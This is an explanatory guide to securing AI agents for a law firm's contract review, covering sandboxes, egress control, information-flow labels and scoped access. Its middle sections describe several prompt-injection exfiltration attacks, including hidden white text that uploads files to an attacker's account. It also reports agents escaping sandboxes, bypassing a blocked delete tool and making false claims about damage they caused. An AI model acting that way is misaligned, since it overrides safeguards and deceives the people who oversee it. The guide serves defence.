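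In a cloud session, the loop and the code both run on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox that Anthropic creates for that session and destroys at the end. The agent requests local files through the desktop app, which can open only the folders the user has connected. Anthropic's overview doesn't specify the kind of isolation, so a firm should ask. As the programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *How we contain Claude across products*, a comment on Anthropic's May account, it is hard to know how far to trust a sandbox without detailed documentation. He praised the account for providing such documentation, but the account describes the desktop version.

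### Where the boundary doesn't apply

Computer use, a feature that lets Claude see the screen through screenshots and click and type in ordinary applications, runs outside the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", and strongly advises against using the feature to handle legal documents or contracts. A firm that chose Cowork for its isolation could easily miss this. Anthropic doesn't offer the feature to Team and Enterprise customers in ordinary Cowork tasks, but an owner can enable it in the newer version that combines Cowork with chat.

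Browsing can also bypass the boundary. Pluto Security found that Cowork used the associate's real Chrome browser, with its existing logins. If the associate had signed in to the firm's document system, the agent could open whatever that login allowed, regardless of which folders the associate had connected. Cowork now uses a browser built into the desktop app by default, but users can still choose their own Chrome. Local MCP servers can bypass the boundary too, because they run with the same rights as any other program on the computer, as Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns. A compromised server could therefore read the whole disk. Administrators can disable local MCP servers on computers the firm manages.

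Code can also run before a boundary is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a folder's settings file contained a command. Claude Code read the file on starting up, and the command ran before the user had said whether to trust the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user accepts. Law firms regularly receive folders from opponents, so they should open each new one in an environment that can't reach anything else.

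If a sandboxed agent can write to its own settings files, it can leave a command there that runs outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the program. Anthropic advises users to block writes to those files. Its researchers have seen Claude models escape from a sandbox to finish a task, with no attacker involved, so a firm can't assume that escapes will come only from hostile code.

### Damage to files the agent may change

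Even a perfect sandbox doesn't stop an agent from damaging files it has permission to edit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of such cases, with 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destruction. They classified 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its work.

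Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% were overwrites, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, and a well-configured sandbox could have helped. In most of the rest, the agent damaged the files it was supposed to be working on. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it made false claims about what it had done. Most users noticed the harm at once, but they were mostly programmers whose software had stopped working. A law firm might not notice for weeks. For example, text recognition might fail on a scanned lease, and the agent might save a page of placeholder text over the scan. If the agent then searched the placeholder and reported no change-of-control clause,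 a reviewer who opened the file would see nothing to contradict it.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the causes by whether the model, the agent program or the user had contributed. One report could have several causes. The table gives those involving the model and the program.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files that the user had asked it to archive |
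| The model didn't follow an instruction | 56 | The instruction dropped out when the program shortened a long session |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led the agent to leak secrets |
| A safeguard in the program failed | 147 | The program blocked its own delete tool, and the agent used a system command instead |
| The program's rules didn't suit the task | 130 | A fixed rule allowed every change in the project folder |

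Sandboxes contributed to the problem in 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, which led users to turn them off, and others let the agent destroy files inside the sandbox. A firm whose sandbox is too restrictive to run text recognition or spreadsheet software can expect staff to look for a way around it.

The study can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows how many sessions went without damage, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost paragraph. Nearly all the evidence comes from coding, but the main pattern probably applies to work on contracts too, since an agent uses the same commands to tidy a folder of leases as a folder of code.

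### Staged changes and snapshots

Zhong and colleagues propose that the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files, should make an agent's changes visible and reversible. They built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that does this. When an agent first edits a file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and directs the agent's later reads and writes to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, the file disappears from the agent's view, but the original stays on the disk. At the end, the user sees a list of these changes and accepts or discards them; the agent can't accept its own changes.

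YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If a formatting tool deletes two documents, the agent can restore the files to their state before the tool ran. Undoing doesn't help once an agent has read a password, so when a program tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS can also pause and ask the user about that file by name.

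The researchers tested this with 11 ordinary-looking commands that secretly did damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases and accepted the result in the other three. For example, one script copied files to a new folder and then deleted the originals, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The changes were still waiting for the user's decision, so the researchers counted the originals as safe. They didn't test whether real people would have spotted the problem.

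The test projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. A review of 400 contracts could produce hundreds of converted files, and one bad overwrite would be much easier to miss. On 112 routine file tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, so staging didn't hinder simple work.

Most firms won't run an experimental Linux filesystem, but they can get much of the benefit by keeping the agent's output in a separate folder until a lawyer moves it into the firm's records. Backups and snapshots need to be somewhere the agent can't write. Git, the version-control system programmers use, usually keeps its history in a folder next to the files, so an agent can delete both.

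### Setting up the environment for the 400 contracts

The firm first has to decide whether to run the agent on the supplier's computers or its own. In a cloud session, the agent's code can't reach the firm's network by default, and the work continues when the associate closes the laptop. But the supplier processes and stores client material beyond the text it sends to the model, and the firm's security software can't monitor the session. A local session keeps the code on the firm's equipment, and Anthropic is testing a way to run a firm's monitoring software inside the virtual machine. But local sessions leave conversation histories on individual laptops, and administrators can't delete these centrally. For a deal like this one, either option can be reasonable if the client has agreed to it.

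A firm on the Enterprise plan that decides against running Cowork in the cloud should check its staff roles as well as the main switch. Running Cowork in the cloud is a separate permission, and Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* warns that a role set to "All capabilities" automatically gains each new one. If the firm later enables the cloud for one team, people working on this deal could gain access too.

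The associate should connect only a folder made for this review, not any folder above it. Connecting the whole "Clients" folder would be slightly quicker but would expose every other matter in it. The firm should also look for symbolic links, which look like files or folders but point somewhere else on the disk. The program has to follow each link before it checks whether access is allowed. Otherwise, a link inside the approved folder could lead to files outside it. Enterprise administrators can set a list of folders that staff may connect, so the choice doesn't depend on each associate.

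The agent should work on copies, with the originals in the data room and a clean set in the firm's document system. Cowork's desktop version can connect a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The copied contracts belong in a read-only folder, because the no-deletion setting wouldn't stop the agent from overwriting a lease with placeholder text. A separate writable folder can hold the converted text, the table and the draft report. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file, but this doesn't prevent overwriting.

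Before the review starts, the firm can record a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each contract. Comparing the codes afterwards shows whether all 400 files are still there and unchanged. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't rely on the agent's account of its own work.

Each matter should have a fresh environment. If the firm reuses one, text from the last client's contracts may still be in a temporary folder when the agent starts on the next client's. Even a new sandbox doesn't guarantee a clean start, because the product may store memory outside it. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, cloud sessions share Claude's memory with the user's chats, while local sessions don't use it. The associate can turn memory off for a task, but only before sending the first message. If memory stays on, a detail from one deal could turn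 up in another, and an instruction planted in a contract could persist after the session in which the agent read it.

Disposing of the environment can also destroy evidence. In a cloud session, Cowork keeps the files it delivers to the user and discards its other working files. The associate should therefore ask for the search script, the converted text and a list of files that wouldn't open, along with the report. Without them, a reviewer can't find out why a contract has no entry. Cloud sessions may also run more slowly with many files, so a firm might try 20 contracts before it runs all 400.

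Credentials should stay outside the sandbox. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like a routine request for help. One step told Claude Code to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so little marked it as suspicious. A sandbox that excluded the file would have prevented the theft.

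Cowork's cloud version keeps the tokens for connected services outside the sandbox and calls those services from elsewhere on Anthropic's servers, so the search script can't steal the token for the firm's document system. But the agent can still request documents through the connector, which uses that token. If the token gives access to every matter in the firm, the isolated environment doesn't stop the agent from requesting another client's file.

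With these settings, a faulty script can ruin only copies and drafts, but the agent can still report false findings or send emails to the wrong people. The agent also needs access to the 400 contracts inside the environment to do its job, so a hostile instruction could still lead it to try to send them out through any network connection the firm has left open.

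## Controlling where client information can go

An agent confined to one folder can still send that folder's contents elsewhere. If the agent deletes a contract, the firm can download it again from the data room, but nobody can undo the disclosure of draft findings to the seller. Confidentiality therefore needs a separate control that limits where information can go after the agent has read it.

### Three conditions for a leak

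Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has some way to send data out. The attack fails if any one of these conditions is missing. When all three hold, the attacker can hide an instruction in the content to make the agent find private data and send it to them.

Some designs keep private data away from the agent. An agent that researches the target company on the public web, with no access to client files, has little to leak. Other designs keep out untrusted content, for example by limiting the agent to the firm's own templates.

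Neither option suits the review of the 400 contracts, because the same files are both private and untrusted. The seller supplied them in confidence, and the seller or one of its counterparties may have planted text in them. The remaining option is to cut off the agent's means of sending data out, which Willison considers the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, does this for ChatGPT by limiting outgoing network requests. Planted text can still make an answer wrong, but using it to extract data becomes much harder.

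Splitting the work between two agents gives only partial protection against planted instructions. If one agent reads the contracts and another emails a report that quotes them, an instruction planted in a contract can reach the second agent inside a quotation. Anthropic warns that an agent may trust such text more because it came from another agent on the same side.

A leak can also happen without an attacker. An associate who has private data and a way to send it can cause one by picking the wrong name from the address book.

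### Six ways out

A network limit on the sandbox covers only connections that start inside the sandbox, but firms often set one and assume that it covers everything the agent does.

| Route | How client information could leave | Does the sandbox's network limit see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplier | The agent program sends contract text to the model | Not if the program runs outside the sandbox; otherwise the firm has to permit the connection |
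| Web requests | The search script uploads a file, or requests a web address with a clause written into it | Yes for the script; no for a browser or fetching tool that runs elsewhere |
| Connected services | The agent saves a contract in an online workspace that outsiders can open | Not if the connector runs outside the sandbox |
| Email | The agent attaches its draft findings to a message | Not if the firm's mail system sends it |
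| Synced folders | The agent saves a file, and a backup program copies it to a shared online folder | No, because the backup program makes the connection |
| The report | The report quotes another client's contract, and a lawyer sends it | No |

Some leaks combine several routes. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let the agent email its own user without approval. The email could contain an image stored on an attacker's website. When the user opened the email, the mail program requested the image, and the image's web address carried data to the attacker. That data could include links that let anyone download the user's files. A network limit on the agent's sandbox would not have caught the request, because it came from the user's mail program.

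Allowing outgoing email from the sandbox creates a similar problem. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an injected instruction can then make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible-looking email.

Unless the firm runs a model on its own computers, it has to send information to the model supplier and rely on the contract to protect it. The terms should state how long the supplier keeps prompts, files and answers before deleting them, whether it trains models on them, and which other companies receive them. Terms can differ between a supplier's consumer and business plans, so the firm needs to check those for the plan its staff actually use. Each connected service also has its own terms. The firm has a claim if the supplier breaks its terms, but they don't restrict what the agent can do. The agent could email client contracts to a stranger without the supplier breaching any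 of them.

### Blocking connections by default

Egress control limits where data can go from the agent's environment. The firm starts by blocking every outgoing connection. If the search script tries to upload the contracts, the connection fails, whatever the reason for the attempt. The firm may need nothing more for this review, because text recognition and searching can run on preinstalled software without internet access.

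Some tasks need a connection, for example to download missing software. The firm then adds the required domain, such as the software maker's, to an allowlist. A list of forbidden domains would be of little use, because an attacker can register a new one in minutes.

A proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs, enforces the allowlist. The sandbox can connect only to the proxy. When the script requests a website, the proxy opens the connection only if the site's domain is on the allowlist.

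A simple proxy can't check much more than the domain, because most web traffic is encrypted. To see which page or account a request concerns, the proxy has to decrypt it. It presents the script with its own certificate, which the firm has set the sandbox to trust. It then reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real website. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, built a security monitor with a proxy of this kind and measured an average delay of about 1.2 milliseconds per request. That delay is small, but the proxy can now read client data and passwords, so the firm has to protect it.

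Willison has also collected several cases in which an allowlist included a domain that an attacker could use. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. Salesforce's agent product still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and showed that the agent would send them details of sales leads.

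An agent can leak client information just by reading web pages. Claude's web-fetching tool could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page the tool had already opened. This rule was meant to stop attackers from getting the agent to put private data into a new address. The researcher Ayush Paul got around it with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. Instructions on the site directed the agent to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter, and its visits spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

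### A leak through a permitted service

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Its researchers connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property files and gave it a Word document that posed as instructions for analysing them. The document also contained an injected instruction in white, one-point text, which a person opening it would almost certainly miss.

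The instruction was for Cowork to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's Files API, a service programs use to store files for Claude, and it included a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost all outside domains, but Anthropic's domain was on the allowlist because the product needs it to work. The proxy checked the destination and let the request through. A loan document with financial figures and partial social security numbers was uploaded to the attacker's account, and Cowork showed the user no approval prompt at any point.

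The researchers used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in this demonstration. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records through the same flaw, so using a better model was not enough to prevent this. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

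Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's own service. Each session has its own token, and the proxy passes only requests that carry it. An upload with an attacker's key now fails even though the domain is still permitted. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that could have made Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers'. But code that takes control of the virtual machine may be able to interfere with a proxy inside it.

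Anthropic now describes an entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function behind it. The same problem arises with any service that has many customers. Suppose the law firm permits a file-sharing company's domain so the agent can collect documents. The seller may have an account with the same company, and a planted instruction could make the agent upload the contracts to that account. The firm's proxy would have to check that each request uses the firm's account, and preferably that it only downloads. If the firm can't check this, it's safer to leave the domain off the list and have the associate fetch the files.

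### When the instruction comes from the user

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts, which shows the risk of relying on a model to recognise intent. Anthropic's model-level defences depend largely on whether the user wanted the action, and here the user had pasted in the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same, and recommends both blocking the upload and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

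The prompt was still a risk after the exercise. Employees posted it in an internal chat to discuss it, and someone noticed that some of the company's agents read that chat. The employees added a marker to the thread so they would know if an agent picked it up. A lawyer who forwards a suspicious clause to colleagues could create the same risk if their AI assistants read incoming email.

All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result shows only that Claude Code followed that prompt consistently. The test didn't measure how often employees fall for such messages or how the agent would handle a cruder request. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has released newer models since.

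Later results on models' resistance are much better, but they concern a different attack. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code in 72 scenarios where the hostile instruction was in material the agent read. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models while another model checked the agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Real attackers can also keep trying. In another test that Anthropic cites, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5 or 6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt.

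*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why a firm should block connections instead of relying on the model to refuse forbidden requests. If a model correctly refuses 99% of those requests, an attacker can search for the other 1%, but a blocked connection stays blocked however persuasive the attacker's wording is. Although better models make successful attacks rarer, a firm shouldn't open a connection just because the model seems able to judge how to use it.

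### Labelling information

An allowlist restricts only destinations, so if it allows emails to a client, it also allows one with another client's contract attached. With information-flow control, software labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, carries those labels into anything the agent makes from the data, and checks them before anything leaves.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for combining labels as part of FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. If the agent makes a new text from two others, the new text counts as trusted only if both of the originals do. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both originals:

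readers(new text) = readers(first) ∩ readers(second)

Suppose the partner, the associate and the client may read most of the 400 contracts, but the seller has restricted one supply contract to the buyer's outside lawyers because the client competes with the supplier. A report that draws on all 400 inherits the restriction, so the software blocks any email of it to the client. A lawyer can take out the restricted prices or decide the report is safe to release. An allowlist that permits email to the client would have let the whole report through.

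CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. Applied to the data room, the design that *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the associate's request but none of the contracts. It writes a short program that opens each contract, extracts any change-of-control clause, builds the table, drafts the report, looks up the client's address and sends the email.
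2. An interpreter, which is software that carries out the program line by line, passes each contract to a second model. This quarantined model can't use tools. It can only return an answer, such as the clause and its page number.
3. The interpreter attaches the source and permitted readers to each answer, and carries these labels through to the report.
4. Before the email goes out, a policy examines the recipient, the attachment and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

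If a contract contains an instruction to send the draft findings to another address, the quarantined model may read it but cannot send anything. The quarantined model also cannot change the plan, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened a contract. If the program took the recipient's address from a contract, the system would record the data room as the address's source, and a suitable policy would block its use.

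Planted text can still make the findings wrong. For example, a false statement that a contract contains no change-of-control clause can produce the answer "none", even when the labels are correct. FIDES has an option to let the planning model use a yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted text, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single yes or no. This doesn't ensure that the answer is correct, and in a contract review that answer may be the whole finding.

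Whether the system catches the associate's mistake with the address book depends on how the firm writes the policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, lets an agent send data if untrusted text played no part in the decision to send, or if every recipient may read the data. Under that policy, the email to the seller's lawyer goes out, because the associate asked for it and the system treats its user's requests as trusted. To stop the email, the firm would need to require both conditions and take the list of permitted readers from its own records for the deal, because a list based on the associate's request would repeat the mistake.

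### The price in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces the original results. None of 963 attacks succeeded with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, and one did with OpenAI's o4-mini. CaMeL with o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the category. With Gemini it completed about half in three categories but only 1.4% in travel, so the share of tasks CaMeL can complete depends heavily on the model.

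In later reruns, CaMeL again stopped almost all attacks, but it left most ordinary tasks unfinished. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-4.1, an older model. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 0.2%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 82.7% to 38.0%.

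The loss has several causes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model has to write a program that handles each tool's output before seeing any, so someone must describe the output's format in advance. The planner also never reads the contracts, so it can't widen its search in response to unusual wording, as an ordinary agent does. Strict policies block legitimate work too. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on.

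These comparisons may underrate CaMeL. Hempel and colleagues tested every system without a person to approve actions, so an action that a lawyer would have approved in seconds counted as a failure. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with an agent that has to ask before every consequential action, as many products do. With the model o3-mini, such an agent finished 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for a version that could see the labels and use them in planning. On this measure, labels save work because a person has to review only the actions that can't be approved from the labels alone.

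The benchmark may also overstate how well the labels work. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks on the messaging tasks even with its policy checks switched off. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text was enough to stop those attacks, so they are a weak test of the labels.

A law firm can't simply add CaMeL to a closed product such as Cowork, because CaMeL replaces the part of the agent that plans. Kairos avoids this by tracking where data came from at the edge of the sandbox. It releases actions that its rules clearly allow and holds doubtful ones for a second model or a person to decide on while the agent keeps working. In the same GPT-4.1 test, 2.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as with no defence. But the second model can be fooled. In another test, where attackers adapted their text to the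 system, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. All of them targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, as a lawyer would by telling it to complete the steps in the seller's closing checklist.

### What the labels depend on

Information-flow control enforces whatever the labels specify, so the labels have to be correct. If the firm takes the permitted readers from an old team list, the software will allow a report to go to someone who left the deal in March. The labels also have to follow the data. Kairos can stop tracking a confidential contract if the agent copies it to another file before reading it, and it may not detect a figure that the agent has rewritten in another form.

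Cautious labelling can block harmless information. A model may draw on anything it has read, so the safe rule is to give its answer every label from that text. In a long task, everything can end up with every label, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. If the agent has opened one restricted contract, the software may refuse to send even a list of file names. Staff who have to override such refusals all day will probably stop reading them.

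Researchers are trying to identify which inputs affected an answer, so that the software can drop the labels on the others. *Sightline* (2026) presents a method that removed more of the unnecessary labels than any of the seven alternatives it was compared with, the best of which removed 38.3%. Such a method must also keep the necessary labels, because wrongly dropping one could release the restricted prices to the client.

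Checking the labels on data does not prevent every leak. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES controls the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose the agent looks up a customer on a public company register whenever it finds a change-of-control clause in that customer's contract. Each request contains only a company name, which is public, but anyone who can see the requests can work out which customers' contracts contain the clause and therefore concern the buyer.

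## Limiting access to one client, matter and task

When the agent requests a file from the firm's document-management system, the system grants or refuses access based on the credential sent with the request, regardless of the sandbox and network limits. If the credential belongs to a partner who can open 240 matters, an instruction planted in one contract could lead the agent into any of them. Security engineers try to avoid this by following the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access the task needs. An agent limited to one matter is just as easy to mislead, but it can't expose the other 239.

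### Whose authority the agent uses

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use the login of the person who started it. If that person is a partner, the agent can open whatever the partner can. The document system records every file the agent opens under the partner's name, so if a client later asks who read its papers, the firm can't tell whether it was the partner or the agent.

Another option is a shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Because one account serves every lawyer, it must be able to open any matter that any of them might need, perhaps 6,000 in all. The log shows that the agent opened a file, but not who asked for it. A lawyer who is barred from a matter can also get around the restriction by asking the agent about it. Security researchers call a program that misuses its greater access on someone else's behalf a confused deputy. *Taming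 Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone app that has no permission to see the user's location and gets it through the settings app. The paper shows that one agent can exploit another in the same way by sending it a message.

The firm can also give the agent an identity of its own. The credential then names both the agent and the associate it acts for, and the agent can open a document only if the associate's rights and the grant for this task both allow it:

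agent's access = associate's access ∩ access granted for the task

The agent can open only the matter its grant covers, even if the associate can open 60. If the firm takes the associate off the deal, the agent loses access too.

| Credential | Matters it opens (illustrative) | What the log shows | What a thief could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's login | 240 | The partner | Everything the partner can open |
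| A shared service account | 6,000 | The agent, but not who asked | Every client's files |
| A separate identity acting for the associate | 1 | The agent and the associate | One matter, until the credential expires |

If a connector accepts only an ordinary login, the firm can create an account that gives access only to this deal. It can then use the agent program's log to find out who gave each instruction.

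### How the agent gets access

Many online services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise a program without giving it their password. For the document system, it would typically work like this:

1. The agent program sends the associate to the document system's login page and requests certain scopes, which are named permissions such as "read documents".
2. The associate logs in and agrees.
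3. The document system issues an access token, a credential that carries those scopes and expires after a set time, often about an hour.
4. The agent program attaches the token to each request, and the document system checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the operation.

Scopes let a firm give agents different permissions. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reporting agent can read data and run analyses, an agent that moves data between systems can read, write and export it, and only a human administrator can change settings.

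Access tokens are short-lived, but the program often also receives a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens for weeks or months without asking the associate again. To end the agent's access, the firm has to revoke the refresh token too. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even after someone has revoked the grant behind it.

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the rules recommend starting an agent with minimal scopes and having it request more when it needs them. Servers must also treat a broad scope as including narrower ones, so a token for editing documents may be enough to read them.

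The software around the agent may not check how it uses this access. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits several software frameworks for building agents. These frameworks let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether each use of a tool is authorised. With these defaults, an agent that has an email tool can write to anyone unless the mail system stops it.

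Access can also spread when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the agent gives the 60 leases among the 400 contracts to a second agent. If it passes on its own token, the second agent can open all the contracts and perhaps send email. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that uses macaroons, tokens to which a holder can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove them. Each macaroon ends in a code calculated with a secret key. To add the restriction "leases only", the first agent calculates a new code from the old one:

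new code = hash(old code, restriction)

The first agent passes on the new code and keeps the old one to itself. The second agent can't work out the old code from the new one, so it can't remove the restriction. The document system has the original key, so it can check the token by repeating the calculation.

The first agent may already have followed a planted instruction by the time it decides how much access to give its helpers. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this for coding agents by limiting access for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool results. The first agent proposes what access each helper should get within that limit.

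### Why "read documents" is too broad for an ethical wall

An ethical wall is a barrier inside a firm that keeps people on one matter from seeing the files of another. Suppose one team advises a bidder for a company and another team, with both clients' consent, advises a rival bidder. The first team's AI agent has a token with the scope "read documents", which also covers reading the rival's files because an OAuth scope specifies a type of operation but not its target (*Beyond OAuth*, 2026).

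The document system therefore has to enforce the wall on every request. It should refuse any document that the associate couldn't open, based on the current team list rather than the one from when it issued the token. It should also refuse documents from the associate's other matters, because the grant covers only this deal. The same checks have to apply to search results, previews and file names, since a name like "Maximum bid, final" reveals something even to a person who can't open the file.

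Copies of documents need the same access limits as the originals. If an AI product builds its own search index of the firm's documents and leaves out their permissions, the agent can quote from a file that the document system would have blocked. *Human in the loop by design*, a guide from the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, recommends permissions for each matter. It also warns that people start copying and pasting when a tool doesn't connect to the firm's access controls. Once someone pastes a contract into another tool, the document system can no longer protect that copy.

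*Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a more precise alternative that turns the user's request into permission for specific operations on specific targets, such as emailing one report to one person. In the researchers' own tests, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that dividing a request into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. A firm shouldn't let its ethical walls depend on how software interprets a request, because it already knows who belongs on each side of them.

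### Rules on individual tool calls

A tool call has a name and arguments, which are details such as the file to open or the address to email. A rule that checks only the name can stop the agent from sending any email. To let it email only the client, the rule has to check the arguments too.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, for example "allow email if the recipient is the client contact". The system applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent usually gets an error message explaining the refusal, so it can try another way to finish the task.

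A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the work continues. Progent then uses a solver, a program that tests logical conditions, to compare the calls that the old and new rules allow. It applies a change automatically only if

calls allowed by the new rules ⊆ calls allowed by the old rules

The model can tighten Progent's rules without approval, but any other change needs it. For example, when the agent looks up the client's address, the model can limit the email rule to that address. If a planted sentence causes the model to add the seller's address, the solver detects that the new rules allow more than the old ones, and Progent requests approval.

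Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, another set of simulated attacks, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent remained about as useful in both tests. The first set of rules alone reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%, and only 6% of later changes needed approval. The researchers assumed a careless user who approved every request, so these results don't depend on a person catching the bad requests.

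For every task in the AgentDojo tests, Progent allowed tools that only read non-sensitive information. A law firm would have to be stricter, because just reading the wrong client's file is a breach. It could add fixed confidentiality rules that the model's rules can't override. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that Progent doesn't address attacks on the text an agent produces. A planted clause can therefore still falsify the report. Progent also assumes that the user's request is safe, so if the associate names the seller's lawyer as the recipient, the model will probably write a rule that allows it.

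MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, works out which permissions a plan needs. According to Zhou and Zhang, it selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. It arranges the scopes by which ones include others, gives them costs and looks for the cheapest set that covers the plan. In outline, it solves

minimise the total cost of the chosen scopes, so that they cover every call in the plan

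MiniScope should choose "read this folder" over "read all documents" when either scope would let the agent open a contract, as long as someone has given the broader scope a higher penalty.

A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. Two sets may each be just enough, with neither including the other. One might expose more people's files, and the other more of each person's information. Someone has to decide which is worse for the client, and MiniScope makes that choice by picking the set with the lowest cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether that set is unique.

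### A policy for the 400 contracts

A partner should be able to read the policy and recognise the job in it. For this review it could be as short as this:

| Action | What the agent may do | Where the firm enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the 400 contract copies and the firm's clause library | Document system and read-only folder |
| Draft | Create files in this matter's "agent drafts" folder, and edit the ones it created | Document system |
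| Send | Email the report once, to the client contact in the firm's matter record, after the partner approves | Rule on the email tool |
| Delete | Remove temporary files that it created during this review | Sandbox |
| Anything else | Nothing | Every system refuses by default |

The access ends when the partner accepts the report or after five days, whichever comes first.

The firm still has to turn each line into settings, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a rule works only if the settings preserve what the policy meant. The sending rule has to check the "cc" and "bcc" fields as well as the main recipient, or the agent could copy the report to someone else. It also has to cover sharing links and calendar invitations, which can carry the same text out of the firm.

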